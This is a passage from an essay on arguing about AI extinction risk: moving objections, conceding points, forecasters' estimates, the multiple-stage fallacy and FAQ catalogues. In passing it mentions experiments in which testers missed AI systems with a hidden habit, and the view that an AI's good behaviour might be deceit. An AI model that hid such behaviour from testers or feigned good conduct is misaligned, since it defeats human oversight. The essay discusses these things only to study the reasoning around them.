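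Everybody is closer to the lawyer's position on superintelligence, because nobody has seen one. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would have no goals of its own and a 30 percent chance that it would have good ones. These objections contradict each other, but he can put forward both, since together they leave only a 10 percent chance of bad goals. If he gave them 80 and 70 percent, he would be in the same position as the man with the kettle, because the probabilities of claims that can't both be true can't add up to more than 100 percent.

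Suppose somebody convinces him that a superintelligence would certainly have goals. The probability of good goals rises from 30 percent to 75 percent, and the probability of bad ones from 10 percent to 25 percent. He will therefore sound more confident that the machine would be kind just after losing the argument that it would want nothing. His confidence should have risen, though Nora might mistake this for stubbornness. She needs to check whether he has also become more worried.

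### What an observer can check

Nora can't see what Ruth believes, but she can ask some questions about how Ruth changes objections:

1. *Did she hold the new objection before the old one fell?* It is best if she mentioned it earlier. A reason that she found only afterwards may still be a good one, but people who go looking for reasons after a defeat tend to look on one side only.
2. *Did she concede the loss?* "You're right about that" is enough. She needn't give up her conclusion.
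3. *Did her estimate move?* It should rise by an amount that fits how much she had relied on the lost objection.
4. *Did the standard of proof stay where it was?* If she changed it, she should say so and give a reason that she could have given before she saw the answer.
5. *Did the refuted point stay retired?* She may bring it back if she has new evidence for it.

Iris does well on all of these. She and Nora meet again after researchers have run the experiment the two of them agreed on, in which the testers missed most of the AI systems with a hidden habit.

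"Then I was wrong about the tests," Iris says. "I told you I'd go up to 15 percent, and I have. I'm less worried than you are because, as I said last time, I still think somebody would notice if the thing behaved oddly once it was out in the world."

"You did," says Nora. "I didn't think much of it then either."

Nora may be right to think little of it, but she can't fairly complain about how Iris arrived there.

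Victor, by contrast, tells his colleague Paula that AI isn't capable of original thought, and that he'll take it seriously when it proves a theorem nobody has proved before. Paula sends him a new proof by an AI system, which two mathematicians have checked. "It's only recombining things people had already written," Victor says. "It would have to invent a whole new field." Paula points out that most mathematicians never do that. "Well, it hasn't got a body," he says, "so it can't do anything." She explains that it could pay people or talk them into helping. "It would need original ideas to talk people into that," says Victor, "and we know it can't have those." When she asks how worried he is now compared with this morning, he says he still isn't worried at all.

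Victor raised the standard as soon as Paula met it. He conceded nothing, didn't change his estimate, and used the refuted claim to support his next one. He may have believed all along that an AI without a body is harmless, and Paula does have to answer that objection. She would be wise to ask him first what he'd accept as an answer.

These questions assume that the old point was refuted, and the person who made it may disagree. Nora may think she has refuted something, but Ruth doesn't have to agree. The questions are also hard to apply to vague claims. If someone says that AI doesn't *really* understand anything, they never set a fixed standard that could be moved. Someone who gave the lost objection little weight may be right to keep the same estimate, and someone who says "I've always thought that" may be honestly misremembering. People may also have innocent reasons for not replying.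 One commenter under *Logical Rudeness* said that he sometimes didn't reply to a counterargument because he thought it was good and wasn't yet sure what to say.

The observer also has to work out which claim was supposed to support which, and people seldom say. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, Alexander says he always turns down grant applications for projects to improve debate, including tools that break arguments into premises and conclusions, because real debates almost never correspond to arguments that anyone could map. Before Nora accuses someone of changing objections, she has to be sure that she is still talking to the same person. *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), from Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, describes how wearying it is when well-meaning newcomers keep opening the same discussion about AI.

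People who argue that AI is a risk have to pass the same tests. Their older writings often stressed how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could use. By 2023, language models could sensibly answer everyday moral questions, and the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that writers at MIRI should count this as good news. They replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" gives them a fair claim to have held that view beforehand. It is harder to say whether they conceded enough. Barnett's point was about specifying the values, which had turned out easier than some of the older essays suggested, yet Yudkowsky's pessimism had if anything grown. Other bad news might justify that. But advocates who treat an AI's bad behaviour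 as a warning and its good behaviour as possible deceit ought to say in advance what behaviour would reassure them.

### "But" and "yes, but"

Open concession is the easiest of these tests to pass. In "'But' vs. 'Yes, But'", Alexander describes people who support a general claim with a false statement and, when corrected, reply "But..." and go on to the next argument. He would like them to say "Yes, but..." instead. They can still keep the general claim, and the other person learns that they have accepted the correction. If Colin says "Yes, it can plan, but why would it hurt us?", he and Anna can go on to discuss motives. Without the "yes", she doesn't know whether he accepts that it can plan, and she may keep trying to make him admit it.

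Making someone admit defeat can easily do harm. A commenter under *Logical Rudeness* said he had won many arguments by whittling away at people's positions until nothing of substance remained. The one thing that could ruin this was making them admit defeat, because they would then fight back ferociously. He preferred to let them leave with their dignity and think it over. Another reader replied that people who never feel defeated will drift back to their old position. The first agreed that they drift back a little, but usually not the whole way. He said that once or twice he had heard people earnestly arguing for the view he had tried to persuade them of two months before.

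All of this is anecdotal, but the two sides are closer than they sound. Alexander asks people to volunteer a "yes", and the commenter warns against pressing them for one. A third commenter added that people are more generous in private, because hostility in public can win them status. Anna would probably do better to ask Colin on the way home whether he still thinks AI can't plan than to demand an answer in front of his friends.

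Some data on concessions by the other party, the person doing the persuading, comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply responsible. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia analysed 3,051 of these debates in *Change My View*, a preprint for a 2026 philosophy of science conference. They used a language model to label the strategies in each reply, such as conceding a point or citing evidence. They also had a model read part of each debate and forecast whether the poster would award a delta, then tested whether the labels improved the forecast.

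Conceding was the strongest positive predictor, with a coefficient of 0.86, followed by showing empathy, with 0.39, and no other strategy had a significant positive association. Deflecting attention (−0.48) and directly challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) were the strongest negative predictors, and even using logic and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.16). The model lets a strategy's effect depend on how persuadable the poster already seemed, so the coefficients show direction and rough strength but don't convert directly into a chance of success.

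One of their examples shows a useful concession. A poster argued that a well-paid job you dislike is better than a badly paid one you enjoy. A respondent who began by telling him there was a problem with his line of thinking failed to persuade him. The one who succeeded began by agreeing that money matters up to a point, then said it matters less beyond a comfortable income, and described turning down a better-paid job.

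Freeborn and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of common ground, the set of things that both people accept. People interpret evidence using their background beliefs, so those with different background beliefs will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two people agree that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 2 percent if companies' safety tests are reliable and 22 percent if they aren't. An optimist who is 90 percent sure the tests are reliable will estimate the overall chance at 4 percent, while a pessimist who is only 30 percent sure will estimate it at 16 percent. If the pessimist concedes that tests have caught more than she expected and becomes 50 percent sure, her estimate falls to 12 percent and the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 12 points to 8.

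In this example, the gap shrinks because the pessimist changed her mind, while the optimist did not. The model therefore covers a sincere concession, but gives no reason to think that a tactical one, which the speaker doesn't believe, would bring anyone closer. Freeborn and colleagues also claim that reducing a gap on a background belief guarantees a proportional reduction in later disagreement, which is too strong. Suppose two people are 99 and 90 percent sure of a claim, and two others are 60 and 50 percent sure. Evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is false leaves the first pair 43 points apart and the second pair only 4, although the first pair began slightly closer together.

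The statistics have limits. The researchers checked only 200 of the labelled replies by hand, and the preprint doesn't yet control for reply length or topic. Some topics may make both concessions and changes of mind more likely. The posters had also asked strangers to argue with them, unlike most people at a library talk.

The most important limit for the whack-a-mole problem is that these concessions come from the person trying to persuade. The evidence suggests that Nora should say "Yes, but..." to Tom, but it doesn't show what happens when Tom has to say it to her. Posters who award a delta have openly admitted to changing their minds, but since the study defines success by the delta, it can't show whether the admission helped the change last. The forum makes such admissions normal, which may be why people there manage them. In most arguments about AI, someone who says "you've changed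 my mind" gets no award and may well be sneered at, as Owen was by Marta.

### Objections overtaken by events

A change of objection is harder to judge when it comes years after the original. A skeptic who said AI could never do something, and who raises a different doubt now that it can, may have learned from the result or may be avoiding what it implies. A lot depends on why the skeptic thought it impossible. A wrong guess about a single task discredits only that guess. But if the prediction followed from a theory about what such machines can learn, the theory should lose some credibility too, and finding a new task that AI can't do won't restore it.

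Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent skeptic with a long public record. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine couldn't become intelligent from text alone. His example was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a text-trained system as powerful as a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

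By the spring of 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering LeCun's question correctly. That wasn't conclusive, because a transcript of the interview was online and the systems might have been trained on it. By 2026, the leading chatbots also handle versions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as one with a phone on a tray on a trolley. But these newer systems learn from images as well as text, so their success doesn't directly test what text alone can teach. The early answers are better evidence that LeCun's prediction was wrong, because they came from systems trained only or mostly on text.

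When he spoke to Fridman again in March 2024, LeCun said that intelligent beings can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that language models could do none of these things, or only in a very primitive way. By 2026, systems built around language models were completing programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours, which is hard to do without planning in the everyday sense. LeCun uses the word more strictly, to mean predicting the consequences of one's actions with an internal model of the world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to work on systems that can do this, and in 2026 he was still arguing that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

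LeCun held his objection about planning before his objection about the table failed, so he didn't adopt one to replace the other. He set out his case for world models and planning in a long paper in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. His main reason for dismissing extinction dates from at least September 2019. "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he wrote that month with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that AI has no drive to dominate because it didn't evolve and has no survival instinct. That argument may be wrong, and instrumental convergence is the standard reply to it, but it doesn't depend on what a machine can learn from text.

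He does less well on concession. The claim about the table was an example of a general theory, and he kept asserting the theory after the example failed, with no obvious loss of confidence. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous". Whether he should have become more worried depends on how much of his calm came from thinking language models were a dead end and how much from thinking no machine would want power. If nearly all of it came from the second belief, the chatbots' answers gave him little reason to worry more. He didn't say in 2022 how his confidence was divided between the two, so nobody can check now.

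## Doubting the conclusion without naming the faulty step

LeCun has always been able to say which claims he rejects, but Walter, a retired accountant who borrowed a book about AI risk from Nora, cannot. When he returns it, he tells her, "I couldn't find anything wrong with it, but I still think something is." She goes through the argument with him step by step, and he agrees that each step sounds right. He still puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 percent, the same as before he read the book.

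Nora would prefer a specific objection, because she could answer it. But Walter may be reasoning well. He thinks a mistake that neither of them has noticed is more likely than such an extraordinary conclusion being true.

### Eight steps at 90 percent

Suppose the argument has eight steps, and Walter is 90 percent sure of each one, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so he should think the argument probably fails somewhere, but he can't say where. If the steps were independent and he learned that at least one was wrong, he would still give any particular step only an 18 percent chance of being wrong.

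This doesn't get Walter down to 1 percent, though. A 43 percent chance of extinction is terrifying, and other routes to extinction could push it higher. To get 1 percent from eight equally doubtful steps, he would have to be only 56 percent sure of each, and someone with that much doubt about a step should be able to say something about why.

In September 2025, a LessWrong commenter discussing *The title is reasonable*, a post defending the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, didn't "get off the train" at any particular point. But the commenter saw no reason to think any of the steps especially likely, and thought that precautions at every stage could make the final outcome extremely improbable. When others asked which precautions, the commenter described training choices that make an AI system less likely to want to harm anyone. The reply was that nobody knows how such choices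 affect what a system wants. They had found a disagreement about alignment after all. Nora might also find where she and Walter disagree by asking him how likely he thinks each step is.

### Rejecting first and finding the mistake later

If Walter really has no particular step in mind, his reasoning goes like this:

1. An argument can look right at every step and still contain a mistake.
2. If its conclusion is less likely than such a mistake, it is reasonable to believe in the mistake.
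3. Human extinction from AI is less likely than a mistake in the argument for it.
4. So it is reasonable to reject the argument without finding the mistake.

A well-known false proof that 1 = 2 shows that the first two premises are sound. Let a and b be equal nonzero numbers.

- Multiply both sides of a = b by a: a² = ab.
- Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b².
- Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
- Divide by (a − b): a + b = b.
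- Since a equals b, 2b = b, and so 2 = 1.

The mistake is dividing by a − b, which is zero. A pupil who can't see this should still reject the proof, because they know that one apple isn't two apples.

The same reasoning applies to perpetual-motion machines. In one old design, a wheel carries weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outward on the way down, which gives the weights more leverage, and fold in on the way up. This is meant to keep the wheel turning for ever, but it fails because more weights are on the rising side at any moment, which makes up for their poorer leverage. A physicist can dismiss the design before working this out, because the law that energy can't come from nothing has held in every kind of machine for well over a century, and it applies to new designs too.

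AI risk has no equivalent of that law. Species often go extinct, and people have contributed to some of those extinctions. Walter's only evidence is that no technology has killed everyone so far. That record covers machines less intelligent than the people who built them, while the argument is about machines that are more intelligent. He and Nora disagree partly about whether the record applies to such machines. His third premise therefore needs its own support, though support weaker than a law of physics could still justify some doubt about the conclusion.

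Philosophers have a saying for what Walter does: "One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens." *One Man's Modus Ponens*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, explains it and collects examples. Nora uses modus ponens when she reasons that the premises are true, that if they are true AI will probably kill everyone, and that it therefore probably will. Walter agrees about what follows from the premises, but he is sure that AI won't kill everyone, so he uses modus tollens to conclude that one of the premises is false. Both forms are valid, and which one a person uses depends on whether they are more confident that the premises are true or that the conclusion is false.

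The philosopher G. E. Moore used this reversal against arguments that nobody can know whether the external world exists. He was surer that he had a hand than he was of any premise in those arguments. Moore could see his hand, but Walter has no similar observation to support his belief that a superintelligence would leave people alive.

A strange conclusion isn't always a sign of a mistake either. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes two examples from the mathematician Gowers. If the square of some fraction is 2, then some whole number is both odd and even. That contradicts what "odd" and "even" mean, so mathematicians conclude that no such fraction exists. If the square of some number is −1, then that number is neither positive, negative nor zero. That only upsets the expectation that every number has a place on a line, and mathematicians accept the square root of −1 as a new kind of number. Extinction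 by AI would be unprecedented, but it wouldn't contradict anything we know.

Anyone can use the reversal to protect any belief, and Gwern warns that it can become a licence for fanaticism. One precaution comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which distinguishes countering an argument (arguing for the opposite conclusion) from invalidating it (showing which step fails). Drescher thinks a firm rebuttal needs both, and that people who only counter each other tend to repeat themselves without settling anything. Walter has at most countered Nora's argument. A skeptic who finds a bad step in it but has no case for safety has only invalidated it, and AI might still kill everyone for some other reason.

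### How much a convincing argument proves

Walter could defend himself by saying that he isn't a good judge of such arguments. Scott Alexander defends this response in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. When he read other cranks, he found them about as persuasive as Velikovsky, but they contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell a good argument about ancient history from a bad one, and he now refuses to be argued out of the standard view, however good the argument sounds.

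Alexander points out that this is correct arithmetic. Suppose Walter starts at 1 percent and finds 90 percent of arguments for true conclusions convincing. If he also finds 90 percent of arguments for false conclusions convincing, then being convinced is no evidence, and he should stay at 1 percent. If only 30 percent of arguments for false conclusions convince him, his odds should triple, to about 3 percent. If only 5 percent do, he should go up to 15 percent. By staying at exactly 1 percent, Walter implies that he can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones, which he hasn't checked. He could try Alexander's test and read the best case that AI will be safe. If that convinces him just as thoroughly, he has some reason to stay at 1 percent.

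But he would then have to distrust the arguments that reassure him too, and he would need another basis for his 1 percent. Alexander could defer to professors of archaeology because they broadly agree with one another, but experts on AI don't. Alexander limits his refusal to subjects that he knows little about and in which deceptive arguments are common. He doesn't extend it to AI, since he has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent.

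The habit can protect people from convincing arguments for bad conclusions. In a comment under the essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics said that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student allowed that Butler may just have been lucky. But Alexander admits that only people without this habit can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. If everyone were like Walter, nobody would examine the case for AI risk closely enough to find the mistake he suspects.

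Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives Walter a better defence in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several separate perspectives, such as a detailed calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count, however dramatic its conclusion. Cluster thinkers also tend to demand stronger support for stranger conclusions, which Karnofsky calls "regression to normality".

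He worries most that a single badly wrong number can ruin a long chain of steps. He mentions a ten-step case for having your body frozen after death, whose author gave each step a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one step really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the result would be worthless, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it. He also imagines a drunk man who has worked out an excellent reason to jump from a height. The man should stay where he is rather than try to adjust his reasoning for drunkenness, since he would be drunk while adjusting it.

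Skeptics like Walter may therefore reason better than they seem to. When a cluster thinker gives one rather unconvincing reason, Karnofsky suspects that they have many others, much as the engineer's remark about computers drew on years of failed prototypes.

However, Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which isn't the same as more accurate beliefs. In his example, it leads a donor to choose vaccinations over research into space colonisation without settling how likely space colonisation is. Cluster thinking might therefore justify Walter in not giving his savings to Nora's cause, but it doesn't justify his estimate of 1 percent. Karnofsky also says he was slow to accept several ideas he later considered extremely important, because he hadn't realised how much work lay behind them. One was the view, held by some people in the effective altruism movement, about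 which global catastrophes are most worrying.

### Failed predictions, calm forecasters and busy insiders

An estimate like Walter's 1 percent usually comes from the outside view, which means judging a claim by the record of similar claims or by other people's opinions, without examining its steps. People who apply it to AI risk mostly point out that earlier predictions of doom failed, that good forecasters aren't worried, and that the people building AI keep building it. Robins tried to quantify all three.

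The most common reason for doubting the conclusion is that past predictions of disaster failed, and people often use this reason carelessly. Astral Codex Ten criticizes intelligent people who cite a single scare that came to nothing, such as overpopulation, global cooling or coffee, and think that settles the matter. A long list of failures would be better evidence than one, but for extinction it has a flaw, because however dangerous the past was, nobody could look back on it unless humanity had survived. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The flaw doesn't affect every failed prediction, though. Many people would have survived the famines that some writers expected in the 1970s, so those writers' mistakes do show that alarmed experts can be badly wrong.

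It is also unclear which historical record to use. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. He then counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human-like species appeared and the one before it died out. The first count suggests a risk near zero, and the second suggests a risk near 100 percent. His account of prehistory is oversimplified, and no earlier species built its successor, but an AI system more intelligent than people isn't obviously comparable to past inventions either. Even the hundred inventions don't justify dismissing the risk. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened in 100 trials gives 1 in 102 for the next trial, which is about what Walter said.

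Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) refused to argue with the pessimists on their own terms. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks the arguments mislead people because it is easier to describe how everything might collapse than how it might hold together, so the longer people talk about the future, the more pessimistic they become.

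Cowen's theory is a real reason to discount a long conversation about doom, but his agnosticism doesn't support a low probability of it. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that shouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance that they kill everyone 1 percent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely. Alexander then says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50 percent chance, which has a similar weakness. A person can be just as uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, cure all disease and leave people alive, or change very little, and these three outcomes can't each have a 50 percent chance.

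Alexander isn't quite fair to Cowen when he summarises him as saying that all will be well because nobody knows anything. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some. He argues for going ahead mainly because he thinks the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could bring immense benefits, and that a pause might let China take the lead. Someone who accepted all of that could still think extinction fairly likely. Alexander's complaint that Cowen gives no probability is harder to answer, because "a distant possibility" could mean 1 percent or 10.

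Forecasters do give probabilities, and the skeptical ones in the *Roots of Disagreement* study gave very low ones, but forecasters don't all agree. In a reply to an optimist, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, mentions that Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, is far more worried than the optimist is. Estimates also go out of date. The skeptics gave theirs in the spring of 2023, and the superforecasters in the earlier tournament turned out to have underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that can be scored within a few years, but nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so their record is only indirect evidence about that risk. Walter probably has no better evidence, but its limits should make him less sure of his 1 percent.

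The behaviour of people in the industry is the weakest of the three grounds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, and they carry on with it. They may be right to, but people whose income and reputation depend on a project are seldom the first to call it dangerous. Others in the industry are worried and carry on anyway. Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his own high estimate of the risk, and most of the AI researchers in the 2026 survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* had already told Cowen to set LessWrong aside, because the heads of the AI companies were worried themselves. A cynic can reply that warnings advertise how powerful a product is, in which case Walter can't learn much from whether people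 in the industry are alarmed or calm.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

When someone doubts a conclusion because the argument for it has many steps, advocates can reply that any argument can be split into many steps. If each step is given a 90 percent chance of being right, an argument has a 59 percent chance of holding in five steps, 43 percent in eight, and 19 percent in sixteen, although it may be the same argument each time. Someone who splits a step in two should be more confident in each half than in the whole, so if the whole step deserved 90 percent, each half deserves about 95.

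This is one form of the multiple-stage fallacy, the error Yudkowsky saw in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description, which includes two mistakes besides failing to raise the later probabilities. People overlook other routes to the same result, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

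The complaint about later probabilities applies especially to Walter. His 10 percent doubt at each of the eight steps is probably the same doubt every time, that arguments of this kind might fool him. If they would fool him at every step or at none, he should count that doubt only once, and the chance that all eight steps hold is 90 percent. The true figure is presumably between 43 and 90 percent.

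The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and multiplied anyway. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gave humanity five chances to escape:

- Nobody ever builds a superintelligence: 10 percent.
- Ordinary training turns out to align it: 70 percent.
- Better methods align it if ordinary training doesn't: 70 percent.
- People shut dangerous systems down after a near miss: 60 percent.
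- A superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity: 20 percent.

The chance that all five hopes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent, a risk he considered insane to run. He said he had estimated each figure assuming that the earlier hopes had failed.

Harms doubts that he took those failures seriously enough. He also objects to taking the outside view of each step separately, and shows that the same trick can make doom look likely. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in every one of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about any particular year gives each a 99 percent chance of survival, the chance of dying at some point is 63 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the chance of each, and adds them up.

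It can still be reasonable to multiply probabilities. Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy included Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can count customers at each stage, and there is no comparable data for superintelligence. Walter's best protection is to estimate the overall probability directly as well and compare the two answers, since a large gap would at least show him that he has more thinking to do.

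### What would move someone like Walter

The US patent office doesn't normally ask inventors for a working model, but it does for perpetual motion machines. Its examiners can therefore reject a design without finding the flaw and still tell the inventor what would change their minds. Walter can't ask for a similar demonstration that AI would cause human extinction. But if he won't say which step of the argument is wrong, he should tell Nora what would change his mind. Otherwise no evidence could count against his view, and there is little point in discussing it with him.

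Karnofsky suggests that to move someone who sees no flaw in an argument but gives it little weight, you have to make the argument less uncertain, and that showing again that it has no obvious flaw isn't enough. He took the case for giving to the world's poorest people more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed with it, and that even skeptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were impressive. Both facts made it less likely that the case contained a hidden mistake, though neither answered an objection.

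A failed search for the mistake should also raise Walter's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that the argument contains a mistake. Suppose a group of capable, motivated critics had a 90 percent chance of finding it if it was there. If they found nothing, his odds should fall to about 10 to 1. Assuming that AI kills everyone if the argument is sound and not otherwise, his estimate would rise to about 9 percent. A second, independent search that was just as good would raise it to about 50 percent. He may doubt that anybody has ever searched that well. Many critics also say they have already found the mistake, though they point to different steps.

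When Nora asks what would change his mind, Walter says he would want to hear from people who had tried hard to refute the argument and had nothing to gain from its being true. She asks how many people, and how worried he would be if they failed. He says he'll have to think about it, and she asks him to write the answer down before she lends him another book.

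## FAQs and catalogues of objections

Nora has explained more than once why it might be hard to pull the plug on an AI system, and she could save time by writing the answer down. A catalogue of objections answers each objection its author expects and lets readers look up their own. Tom can go straight to the answer about pulling the plug, and Iris to the one about testing. The author also doesn't need to find the right order for the answers, which Yudkowsky couldn't do when he wrote "AGI Ruin".

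The form is older than research on AI risk. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether one could pass for a person in written conversation. He then replied to nine objections:

1. *Theological.* Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and machines don't have one.
2. *Heads in the sand.* Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible.
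3. *Mathematical.* Results such as Gödel's theorem show that any given machine must fail on some questions.
4. *Consciousness.* A machine that writes a sonnet feels nothing while writing it.
5. *Various disabilities.* A machine will never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream.
6. *Lady Lovelace's.* A machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
7. *Continuity of the nervous system.* The brain doesn't work in separate steps, as a digital computer does.
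8. *Informality of behaviour.* No set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, so people aren't machines.
9. *Extrasensory perception.* People may be telepathic, and a machine presumably wouldn't be.

Turing thought the second objection called for consolation more than refutation. He took surprising trouble over the first, replying in theological terms even though he accepted none of its theology. He argued that saying God couldn't give a machine a soul limits God's power.

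Turing also noticed that he couldn't discuss every objection in the same way. He thought people with the mathematical objection would mostly accept his test as a basis for discussion, while people with the first two objections probably wouldn't care about any test. He also saw one objection turn into another. To critics who said that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him all the time. He expected them to answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He wrote that this led back to the argument from consciousness, which he had already dealt with.

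After replying to nine objections, Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view. Refuting the objections to a claim doesn't establish it. Walter couldn't find anything wrong with Nora's book, so he has no objection to look up, and a longer list wouldn't help him.

### Five catalogues

Victor's complaint that AI can't have original ideas is Lady Lovelace's objection, which also appears in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of objections. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sorts 35 named objections into six groups and answers most of them in a few sentences. He lists another 25 without answers, as possible future work, because objections multiply too fast for any survey to cover them all. He gives only the names of eight others, including "Emus" and "My Roommate", because he considers them too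 weak to describe.

Two years later, a second *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) was about three times as long as the first. It sorts objections by the mistake it attributes to the skeptic, whereas the LessWrong taxonomy of Fizzlers and Solvabilists sorts people by the step they deny. For example, the survey puts the belief that superintelligence is centuries away under "Crux of Time Illusion".

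Scott Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ" (2016) is one long page that works best read from top to bottom, because each question is a doubt that a reader might have after the previous answer. It numbers some follow-ups beneath the question they came from. It reads a little like a conversation, provided that the reader would have raised the same doubts at the same points. LessWrong's editors have added a note that it is several years out of date and doesn't cover systems like GPT-4.

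AISafety.info, which the YouTuber Rob Miles started, is much larger. It had 280 answers when volunteers opened it for public comment in autumn 2023, with hundreds more in draft. *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a forum post inviting beginners to ask questions they had been afraid to ask, promotes the site as a single point of access to the subject. Readers can also put questions to a chatbot. According to the site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot searches a chosen collection of writing on AI safety, has a language model summarise the relevant passages, and links to them. It sometimes makes things up, so readers need the links to check its answers.

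The newest of the five is the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Before publication, MIRI expected the supplement to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words. *Resources for Introduction* says that it wasn't designed to be read from end to end and invites readers to submit any question they can't find there. The supplement lists questions for each chapter of the book, with a one-line answer and a reading time beside each question. For example, the short answer to "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" is "They won't", and the full answer takes six minutes to read.

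| Catalogue | Size | How a reader finds an answer | Follow-up objections | Current to 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence FAQ" | One long page | Reads down the numbered questions | Some, under the question they follow | No |
| AISafety.info | 280 answers in 2023 | Browses, or asks a chatbot | Footnotes, further reading, chatbot | Hard to tell, as answers can be undated |
| Yampolskiy | 35 objections answered, 25 more listed | Headings in six groups | Rarely | No, published in 2021 |
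| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | About three times as long | By type of alleged mistake | Sometimes | No, published in 2023 |
| Supplement to the 2025 book | Planned at 150,000 words or more | By chapter, with one-line answers | Often, as separate questions | Recent, with less new material planned for 2026 |

The last entry is based on a December 2025 fundraising appeal, in which MIRI (2025) said it expected to produce less new content in 2026 and to help other people use its existing content.

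Some answers remain sound as they age. Yampolskiy replied to Lady Lovelace's objection by pointing to AI systems that had already produced something new, and there are more of those now than in 2021. Answers about what companies do when their systems misbehave become outdated much faster.

### Why catalogues grow

Suppose there are ten equally common objections, and Nora's catalogue answers three. If she cares only about the objection each reader would raise first, 30 percent of readers will find theirs answered.

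Many people have more than one objection, though, as the British poll showed. Suppose each reader has three of the ten objections, and every combination is equally common. There are 120 possible combinations, and only one matches the three objections Nora has answered, so 1 reader in 120 will find answers to all three of their objections. If she answers eight objections, she fully covers 56 of the 120 combinations, or 47 percent.

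| Objections answered | Readers whose opening objection is answered | Readers with all three answered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The ninth answer adds 23 percentage points to the last column, and the tenth adds 30. An author who wants to satisfy people with several doubts therefore has the most reason to keep writing when the catalogue looks nearly finished. Real objections aren't equally common, so late additions usually add less than this, but readers keep submitting new objections.

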